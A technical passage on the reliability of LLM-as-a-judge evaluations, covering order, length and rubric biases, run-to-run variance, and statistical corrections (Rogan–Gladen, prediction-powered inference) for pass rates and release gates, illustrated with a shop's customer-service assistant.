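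Results from 2026 conflict on whether LLM judges have an order bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) compares ordinary LLM judges with "typed decision models", which return a verdict without an explanation. All of the typed decision models had an order bias, but none of the 2026 LLM judges did. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (November 2026) reported large order effects in an experiment where four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and on 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

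The age of the models may explain part of this, since GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 both date from 2025, but it can't explain all of it. If each pair appears in both orders, an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. In the MT-Bench tests by Norman and colleagues, the share of first-answer choices differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 points for GPT-5.4 and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, though Norman and colleagues had switched off its built-in reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to order.

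The effect of answer order also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by only 4 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on news summaries and found 908 pairs on which the order affected its verdict. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in one it chose whichever came first both times. GPT-4o-mini also leaned heavily towards the second summary in that experiment, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A team therefore can't infer even the direction of a judge's bias from tests on another task.

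Close pairs are especially hard to judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable two Qwen3 models were when judging the same pair of answers. Their instability scores were about 0.13 and 0.16 on easy pairs, and about 0.38 and 0.41 on hard pairs. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference.

Whether order biases a comparison depends on how the team arranges the answers. A judge might pick the second answer on 53% of pairs regardless of quality and decide the other 47% on merit. If the new prompt's answers always come second, the new prompt will win about 76% of comparisons even when the two prompts are equally good. Randomising the order removes this advantage, but the position-driven verdicts still pull the win rate towards 50%. A new prompt that would win 60% of comparisons on merit would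 win about 55%, and the team would need more than four times as many comparisons to distinguish that from an even split as it would with a judge unaffected by position.

Zheng and colleagues recommend calling the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Inconsistent pairs become ties. If the team then excludes ties, the share is 60% again, but only 47% of the pairs are left to estimate it from. The team can instead average the judge's probabilities over the two orders, which removes the bias by construction. Both methods double the number of calls. Zheng and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 three examples of good judgments, which raised its consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive.

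Some teams offer the judge an "Equal" option instead. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts steady preferences separately from steady "Equal" verdicts. This distinction matters because a judge that always answered "Equal" would be perfectly consistent but no help in choosing a prompt. Drift alerts avoid the whole problem because the judge sees only one reply at a time.

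### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

By 2026 length bias seemed to have almost disappeared. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for each of the 21 judges. They suggest that teams using standard pairwise rubrics no longer need to prioritize length bias, but they warn against extending the result to other rubrics and tasks.

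There is reason to doubt even the narrower conclusion. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that both human raters and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers in the MT-Bench data. Even an unbiased judge that usually agrees with those raters should therefore show some correlation with length. A correlation of almost exactly zero is odd, and may result from how Norman and colleagues calculated it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* did find that the 2026 LLM judges were biased towards verbose answers, more so than the typed decision models.

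Length bias can't be randomised away like order bias, because one version produces the longer answers. If both prompts produce replies of similar length, most of the bias cancels. But a prompt that makes the assistant warmer will probably also make it wordier, and the judge may reward the extra words. This affects single scores as much as pairwise verdicts, so it can distort all three decisions. The shop's dashboard could show a false improvement after a change that only made replies longer.

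Commey lists adjusting scores for length as a remedy, but this has its own risk because a longer reply is sometimes better. For example, the shop wants the judge to prefer a reply that mentions the 15% fee over a shorter one that omits it. A safer first step is to repeat the 2023 test on the shop's own data by padding some replies without adding information and checking whether their scores rise.

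### Rubric wording

Small changes to a judge's instructions can greatly change its verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in their prompt, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 was biased towards the first answer fell from 75% to 11%, and the share on which it was biased towards the second rose from zero to 29%. Much of the apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the label "Assistant A".

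The prompt also affected accuracy. In 20 tests on maths problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times under the default prompt. This fell to six when it was told to solve the problem itself before grading, and to three when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as a reference answer.

The order of items within a rubric can also affect a judge's scores. Dussert ran the compliance checklists in their original order, in reverse and in a shuffled order, and found that the order could lower a judge's agreement with the reference labels by up to 25 percentage points. The study used 49 cases and models of at most 7 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger judges, but it is a reason for caution for teams that use a small model to save money.

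*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a more careful test on six open models, all larger than Dussert's. It varies the order of the criteria and of the score options, such as whether the rubric lists 1 or 5 first. In the balanced version, the judge grades each output ten times on a five-point scale, with every score appearing equally often in every position. The baseline is ten calls that all use the same order. This is a good control because averaging any ten calls removes some random noise, and without it the benefit of reordering would look larger than it is.

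If each judge call asks about only one criterion, the order of the criteria can't affect the score. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, test agents this way, with a separate call for each subgoal and a majority vote over several runs. Because this is part of a larger method, they don't isolate how much separate calls improve accuracy. Separate calls also multiply the cost. With six criteria and three runs each, a suite of 150 answers takes 2,700 calls, or $27 to $135 at Commey's rough prices.

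Splitting up the criteria doesn't help if a criterion is ambiguous. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, the participants all had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the hash character, which matched only one participant's grades.

When a team scores two versions with the same rubric, overly strict or lenient wording affects both scores, and much of the effect cancels out when they are compared. The effect remains when a release gate compares a score with a fixed threshold, so a slightly stricter rubric can block a release that is no worse than the last one. Changing the rubric also distorts any comparison with earlier scores, so the team has to rescore the old version's outputs.

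### Repeating the same call

The simplest experiment is to send the judge the same input again. Most teams set the temperature to zero for judging, which should make the model choose its most probable output every time, but hosted models still vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges on three benchmarks in September, with fixed model versions and a temperature of zero. The rate of varying verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was about 40% on close calls.

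Two other papers from 2026 give similar figures. *Jagged Judges* reports that frontier judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on repetition. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports the same range for its LLM judges, which repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. Judges are less consistent at higher temperatures. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0 but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier call LLM judges' ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

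This kind of noise doesn't bias a comparison between versions, but it makes the result less certain. If 5% of verdicts change between runs, about seven or eight change in a suite of 150. Some go from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, so the pass rate would typically move by about 2 percentage points with no change to the product. A shift of that size hardly matters if the gate is 80% and the assistant normally scores 90%, but it can decide the outcome if the gate is 98%.

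Variation between runs makes retries risky. If a bad change has a 30% chance of passing on any one run, an engineer who tries three times has a 66% chance of getting it through. The team should set the number of runs in advance and use all the results.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends rerunning comparisons a few times and using judges from more than one model family. It tested 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. Twelve of the expected results held every time the main judge repeated the comparison, but only eight held with every judge, and every judge contradicted the same two. Switching judges therefore changed more results than rerunning the same one. Using a second family also offers some protection if a judge favours outputs from its own family.

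A majority vote works best on items where the judge is rarely wrong. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of runs, the majority of three runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. On a close call, where the judge gives the right verdict on 60% of runs, the majority is right only 65% of the time.

Voting doesn't remove systematic errors, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest order bias. Norman and colleagues therefore advise teams to measure repeatability and order bias together, with at least three runs, and to switch off response caching, because a system that returns a stored answer will look perfectly consistent.

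### A product's own traffic and rare failures

A team can run most of these tests on its own data fairly cheaply. The published versions use general questions, nearly always in English, and Norman and colleagues ran theirs within a five-week period on models that the providers may have updated since. Many benchmarks also pair a right answer with a wrong one. The shop's replies are mostly good, and the bad ones tend to be bad because of a detail of its policy that no public benchmark covers.

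Rare failures are the hardest to test for. Suppose one reply in 500 promises compensation that the shop doesn't offer. A random calibration set of 200 replies has a 67% chance of containing no such promise, in which case the shop would learn nothing about whether its judge can detect one. To collect 20 examples, the managers would have to read about 10,000 replies. Engineers can write examples much more quickly, but this tests the judge on wording they imagined rather than the wording the assistant will use.

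A fixed list of questions can also miss failures that develop over a conversation. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) followed a chat agent in production through 257 evaluation runs over about three months. In one test, a judge scored the agent's answers to a fixed bank of questions. In another, a language model played a user with a goal, and a judge assessed whether the user achieved it. In a typical failure, the agent correctly identified the best option, but when the user asked it to apply that option, it only explained where to find the settings.

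Within a single round of testing, quality scores for the conversations and for the answers to fixed questions were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.14. Over the whole period, some correlations were negative, down to −0.46, so conversation scores sometimes fell as fixed-question scores rose. The users were simulated and LLM judges produced both sets of scores, so Maiorano's results can't establish which test, if either, predicts whether real customers get what they came for.

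## Estimating a true pass rate from an imperfect judge

A team that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can use the share of outputs the judge passes to estimate the share that people would pass. Epidemiologists have long used the same arithmetic to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction removes the judge's bias, but it also shows how uncertain the figure is. For the headphone shop, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points rather than the apparent 4.

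### How judge errors distort the pass rate

Let θ be the true pass rate, q1 the sensitivity and q0 the specificity. Good outputs that pass make up θ·q1 of the total, and bad outputs that pass make up (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The raw pass rate p is their sum:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

p = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1)·θ

The slope, q0 + q1 − 1, is Youden's J. The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6 and p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. This is why the dashboard shows only 60% of any change in true quality.

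| True pass rate | Raw pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |

The judge's false passes and false fails cancel out when the true pass rate is 75%. The raw pass rate is too low when the true rate is above 75% and too high when it is below.

A threshold on the raw pass rate therefore rarely equals the true pass rate it requires. The release gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires a task success rate of at least 80%. If the shop set its gate at a raw 80%, it would require a true rate of (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.6, or about 83%. Switching to a more lenient judge, for example one with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.5, would lower the required true rate to about 67%, even with the threshold still at 80%.

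### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

A raw rate of 78% becomes (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, which is 80%.

The shop only has estimates of p, q0 and q1, and each adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that counts all three. Their simple variance formula is

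Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of test outputs that only the judge has scored, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. Suppose the judge passes 390 of 500 test outputs, and the calibration set has 100 bad and 100 good outputs.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 500 test outputs | 0.78 × 0.22 / 500 | 0.000343 |
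| 100 bad calibration outputs | 0.2² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 | 0.000084 |
| 100 good calibration outputs | 0.8² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 | 0.000576 |
| Total | | 0.001003 |

Dividing the total by J² (0.36) gives 0.00279, whose square root is 0.053. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±10 points, so the true rate is probably between 70% and 90%. A team that ignored the judge's errors would use only the first row and report 78% ± 4 points.

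More test outputs wouldn't narrow the margin much. Even with an unlimited number, it would be about ±0.08, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval. They add a few imaginary passes and fails to each count, shift the centre a little, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. For the shop, it runs from 70% to 92%. They make these adjustments because Rogan and Gladen's original interval relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes.

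Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the shop's, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The naive interval almost never contained it, except at a few true rates. They also tested their interval on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

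The correction is least reliable when the judge is weak, because it divides by J. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a judge whose J was 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. At a J of 0.09, a one-point error in the raw rate becomes an 11-point error in the corrected rate. The interval also includes zero, where the verdicts carry no information and the correction is undefined. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its interval before relying on any corrected figure.

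The formula can even give an impossible estimate. If the shop's judge passed 93% of outputs, the estimated true pass rate would be 105%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the same estimator often produced negative rates of disease. An estimate of 105% could come from sampling error, or from the judge being more lenient now than it was on the calibration set.

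### Dividing a labelling budget

In the shop's example, the good calibration outputs contribute about seven times as much uncertainty as the bad ones. Most outputs are good, so an error in the sensitivity affects more of them. The shop should therefore label more good outputs than bad ones. For judges that are fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

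For the shop, this is 0.282 × √3, or 0.49, so with 200 labels the team would label about 66 bad outputs and 134 good ones. The team doesn't know q0 and q1 in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot set of perhaps ten outputs of each kind, then using the estimates from it to divide the remaining labels.

The gain is small here. The margin falls from ±10.3 points to ±9.8, the same reduction that about 37 extra labels would give at an equal split. The managers also can't know whether a reply is good until they have read it. To find 66 bad replies when one in five is bad, they would have to read about 330, and by then they might as well use all 330 labels. Searching only among the replies the judge failed wouldn't work, because the judge would then appear to catch every bad reply. The shop's original random sample, with 160 good replies and 40 bad ones, gives ±9.9 points,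 so for a product with a pass rate near 80%, a random sample is almost as good as the ideal split.

A more serious objection is that the managers may not need the judge at all. If they ignored it and labelled 200 random outputs of the new version, their margin would be ±5.5 points, about half that of the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than labelling alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can score unlimited outputs, both must be above about 89% at a true pass rate of 80%, and above about 93% at a true pass rate of 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

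The correction is useful because the managers can label a calibration set once and use it to correct the judge's scores for many later releases, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Labelling 200 outputs of every candidate instead would take them days each time, and each result would apply only to that candidate.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the team does have fresh labels, it can combine them with the judge's verdicts more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. To estimate a pass rate, it takes the judge's raw rate on the test outputs and subtracts the average gap between judge and people on the calibration set:

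θ = p(test) − [p(calibration) − human pass rate(calibration)]

In the shop's random sample of 200 outputs, the judge passed 78% and the managers passed 80%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds this 2-point difference to the judge's pass rate on new outputs, so a raw rate of 78% becomes 80%. PPI does not estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity. In its basic form, it assumes that the calibration and test outputs are random samples from the same population.

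Under that assumption, PPI has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

But plain PPI can still be less precise than the human labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges. PPI++ is a version that gives the judge's verdicts a weight, λ:

θ = human pass rate(calibration) + λ × [p(test) − p(calibration)]

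Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels and how many of each there are. For the shop, it is about 0.4. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass/fail verdicts, no standard estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than PPI++ with the best weight.

With 500 judged outputs and 200 random labels, their variance formulas give these margins for the shop:

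| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.9 points |
| Plain PPI | ±6.3 points |
| Managers' labels alone | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points |

Without a judge, the managers would have to label about 263 outputs to get ±4.8 points, so the 500 verdicts save them about 63 labels. That is a modest saving for a judge that agrees with the managers 86% of the time, and there is less to gain when the judge is no more capable than the system it scores.

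With very few labels, even PPI++ can make the estimate worse, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This is only a rough guide for pass/fail data, which aren't normally distributed. The minimum is 0.15 with 49 labels and 0.07 with 200, and the shop's judge, at 0.58, is far above both.

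Chen and colleagues ran a test of about that size. They used 10% of the human votes on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena as the calibration set (41 to 49 votes), with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Their 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the usual formula, the calibration votes alone would give a width of about 24 to 26 points. The comparison supports their ranking of the three methods, but judges this weak seem to have added no precision beyond what those votes already gave.

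### When test and calibration data differ

The ranking changes when output quality changes. In the week when only half the replies are good, the shop still uses its old calibration set, in which 80% were good.

| Method | Ordinary week (true rate 80%) | Bad week (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 78% | 60% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% | 50% |
| Plain PPI | 80% | 62% |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.4 | 80% | 73% |

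In the bad week, the judge's pass rate is 10 points higher than the managers' would be, but plain PPI still adds the usual 2 points. PPI++, which gives the narrowest interval in an ordinary week, gives the most misleading answer in a bad week because it relies most heavily on the old human pass rate.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. When they held the true rate of the test data at 50% and varied that of the calibration data from 25% to 75%, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased. Chen and colleagues assume random sampling throughout and leave such shifts to future work, so the two papers don't conflict.

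A team can create the same problem by deliberately choosing its calibration outputs. If it chose 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the judge would pass 120 and the managers 100, a gap of 10 percentage points. Plain PPI would subtract that gap from the shop's raw 78% and give an estimate of 68%, although the true pass rate is 80%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version of PPI for data in which the share of each label has changed. They used it with labels from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. It inverts the table of error rates, so for pass/fail verdicts it gives the same estimate as Rogan–Gladen. A second version handles a known change in the inputs. If returns questions rose from 20% of the shop's traffic to 40% in January, the shop would give each labelled returns reply a weight of 2 and every other labelled reply a weight of 0.75. This weighting works only if the managers would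 still pass the same share of replies to each kind of question.

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If a prompt that leads to firmer promises cuts the judge's specificity from 70% to 50% while the true pass rate stays at 80%, the raw rate rises to 82% and the corrected rate to 87%, so the correction increases the error from 2 points to nearly 7.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could change the error rates in this way. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group's pass rate, and combining the results. Each group then needs its own labels.

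Evidence from other domains suggests that a judge's error rates don't transfer well. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, tested how well GPT-4o judged whether answers stuck to their sources, using 100 examples from each of 12 public datasets. The correlation between its verdicts and the reference labels ranged from 0.04 to 0.62 across the datasets. GPT-4.1-nano did much worse overall, although its output was always correctly formatted and its explanations were plausible. The consulting firm that runs AGO therefore checks the judge against human labels for every client, and again whenever the judge model changes.

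For a release gate, PPI++ is the better choice if people have labelled a random sample of the candidate's own outputs. If the labels come from an earlier version, Rogan–Gladen is safer, though the team should still label some of the candidate's outputs to check the judge's error rates. Using one calibration set to compare two versions is even riskier, because the judge may make different errors on each.

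### From an interval to a gate rule

Suppose the shop wants a true pass rate of at least 80%. It could block a release unless the lower end of the interval is above 80%, or block it only if the upper end is below 80%. The first rule requires evidence that a release is good enough before it ships, while the second lets it ship unless there is evidence that it isn't.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the first rule into a threshold on the judge's raw pass rate. The threshold is the raw rate that corresponds to the required true rate, plus a safety margin for the uncertainty in both the test set and the calibration set. Here, the required true rate of 80% corresponds to a raw rate of 78%. With 500 test outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the margin is 1.645 × √0.001003, or 5.2 points, so the judge must pass at least 417 of the 500 outputs, or 83.4%. A version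 with a true rate of exactly 80% has about a 5% chance of getting through.

By the same formulas, the rules would let releases through this often:

| Rule | Raw rate needed | True rate 70% | True rate 80% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound must clear 80% | 83.2% | under 1% | 5% | 60% |
| Best estimate must reach 80% | 78.0% | 3% | 50% | 98% |
| Upper bound must reach 80% | 72.8% | 40% | 95% | over 99% |

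The strict rule blocks 40% of versions with a true pass rate of 90%, and the lenient rule lets through 40% of versions with a true pass rate of 70%. In its 2012 guide to whether products meet their specifications, ISO/IEC calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The strict rule limits the consumer's risk, so it suits a shop that must honour whatever its assistant promises. The lenient rule suits cases where a bad release is easy to reverse or a blocked change may be an urgent repair.

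Reducing both risks requires more information. If the managers labelled 200 random outputs from the candidate itself, a strict gate would let through about 99% of versions with a true rate of 90%, and only 5% of those at the limit. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when a judge beats direct labelling in a test like this, and the shop's judge is far from meeting it. They prefer their own method to PPI because it shows how the judge errs, but they also find that PPI usually lets through more good versions.

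The percentages in the table are averages over many possible calibration sets. A team that uses one set for twenty releases will repeat that set's error in each one. If the set overestimates specificity by chance, for example, the gate will be consistently too strict or consistently too lenient. Feng and colleagues also warn against choosing a judge using the same data that will later be used to estimate its error rates, because the chosen judge will look better than it is.

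A gate can also refer a version to a person instead of releasing or blocking it. The shop could release a version with a raw rate above 83.2%, block one below 72.8%, and have a manager read a sample of outputs for anything in between. AGO has a similar middle outcome. It estimates the probability that a candidate is more than 3 points worse than the current version, and its stricter setting sends the release to a person at 40% and blocks it at 80%.

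Zeloni and colleagues ran simulations comparing this gate, AGO, with a naive rule that releases any candidate whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points lower. When the candidate's true pass rate was 5 points lower and each version had 200 test cases, the naive rule released it 29% of the time and AGO released it 22% of the time. But AGO also held up 24% of candidates that were no worse, compared with 18% for the naive rule. With 20 cases per version, AGO still released 33% of the worse candidates and held up 49% of those that were no worse. Under a looser setting, which called for review at 50%, AGO released about as many worse candidates as the naive rule did.

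The simulation leaves out the judge's errors, so these results are probably optimistic. With the shop's judge, true quality would have to fall by more than 8 points to produce a 5-point fall in the scores.

### Scores with more than two values, and mistaken labels

The arithmetic above treats each verdict as pass or fail. A judge that uses a five-point scale has 20 error rates to estimate instead of two, since it can mistake each score for any of the four others. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale with a judge that favoured the middle scores. Out of 1,000 items, 250 deserved a "weak accept", and the judge gave that score to 312. With 200 calibration items, the correction brought the estimate down to 265, but the corrected estimate varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected count. A team can avoid estimating so many error rates by converting the scores to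 pass or fail first, or by using PPI, which can correct an average score directly.

Every method here also assumes the human labels are correct. In the shop's calibration set, the judge failed 16 replies that the managers passed. Suppose the judge was right about eight of them because the managers didn't notice that those replies left out the restocking fee. The judge's real sensitivity would then be 95% and its specificity 75%, and a raw pass rate of 78% would mean a true rate of 76%. Using the managers' labels, the shop would instead estimate 80% and approve a release whose true rate is below the bar.

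## Comparing two prompt or model versions

A team choosing between two prompts can use a judge that gets both pass rates wrong, as long as its error rates are the same for both. The judge then scores the better prompt higher but understates the difference. But a new prompt changes the replies, and the judge's error rates may change with them. The worse prompt can then score higher, and a correction based on labels from only one version can widen its false lead. Small test suites and picking the best of many candidates add further errors.

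### When the judge's errors cancel

The raw pass rate is (1 − q0) + J·θ, where q0 is the specificity, J is Youden's J and θ is the true pass rate. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, subtracting one raw rate from the other removes the first term:

p_B − p_A = J × (θ_B − θ_A)

The shop's judge has a J of 0.6, so it measures a real gain of 5 points as 3 points. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats this as the benign case, because the judge shrinks the difference but doesn't change its direction.

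Suppose that prompt B makes the assistant write more persuasively and, like a prompt that leads to firmer promises, lowers the judge's specificity from 70% to 50%. The judge's sensitivity stays at 90% and the true pass rate at 80%.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% | none |
| Raw pass rate | 78% | 82% | 4 points |
| Both corrected with A's calibration | 80% | 86.7% | 6.7 points |
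| Each corrected with its own calibration | 80% | 80% | none |

When both versions share a calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the raw difference by J, so it can't change which version scores higher. The correction restores a real difference that the judge has shrunk, but in this example the judge created the whole difference, and dividing by 0.6 makes it larger. Prompt B could even have a true pass rate of 70%, ten points below A's, and still tie with A at a raw pass rate of 78%.

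If the judge's error rates differ between versions, they add this amount to B's lead:

θ_B × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ_B) × (change in specificity)

When 80% of replies are good, a 5-point rise in sensitivity gives B the same false gain as a 20-point fall in specificity.

Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that the bias depends on how the errors differ between the two groups, not on the test's overall accuracy. It recommends validating a judge for one particular comparison, defined by the outcome, the two prompts, the population and the sampling plan.

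A team can easily overlook the problem because the judge hasn't changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each release changes the outputs a frozen judge assesses. Comparing two models may be riskier than comparing two prompts for the same model, because some judges favour text from their own model or related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore advises measuring error rates for every pair of judge and model. Using the judge on live traffic in an A/B test has the same problem, because the judge would still assess two different kinds of reply.

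### A correction that made the wrong model win

Fiedler tested shared calibration in simulations and on exam questions. In the simulations, model B was 5 points more accurate than model A, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity on each model.

Fiedler first varied J on model A while keeping it 0.05 higher on model B. Even with this small mismatch, the 95% intervals from the shared correction missed the true difference too often at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. Fiedler then held J at 0.3 on model A and raised it on model B. With no mismatch, the raw scores would differ by only 1.5 points, when the true difference is 5. Once the mismatch reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores.

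Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed much of the bias, but the estimates were very noisy. PPI++, which in Fiedler's tests always used labels from the model it was estimating, did better in both sets of simulations.

Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the exam questions, which came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were already in service and Gemma 3 were the challenger.

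In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates of its lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
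| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores made the better model look clearly worse, and the shared correction multiplied the error by about 2.2 with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 with Gemma 4 31B. Most of the error came from differences in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, which by the formula above would lower Gemma 3's raw score by about 19 points. The shared correction then divided the raw difference of −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38, which gives about −33. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the lead at about three times its real size.

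### Warning signs

Fiedler proposes that teams report J and also the difference in J between versions, with a confidence interval for the difference. In biology, this difference was a clear warning sign. With Mistral Large, it was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

In maths there was no such warning, because the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Gemma 3 was ahead by only 0.3 points, but the raw scores put it behind by 4.6 points with one judge and 3.8 with the other, and the shared correction widened these gaps to 8.9 and 5.7. The intervals for all four gaps excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference in J as a reason for doubt, but doesn't treat a small one as proof that sharing a correction is safe. When there are signs of a problem, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable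 number.

Comparing J can also miss a judge that is more lenient on one version. Suppose the shop's judge is 5 points more sensitive and 5 points less specific on prompt B than on prompt A. J is 0.6 on both prompts, but if both have a true pass rate of 80%, the judge passes 78% of A's outputs and 83% of B's. Similarly, on Fiedler's engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and the raw scores gave Gemma 3 a lead of 9.3 points when its real lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the one for specificity did not. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

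These checks need many labels. If the managers labelled 200 random replies from each prompt in the persuasive-prose example, the estimated difference in J would be about −0.20, give or take 0.22, so the shop couldn't rule out that J was the same for both prompts.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because a different set of test questions would give a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running both versions on the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of the effect of question difficulty cancels out.

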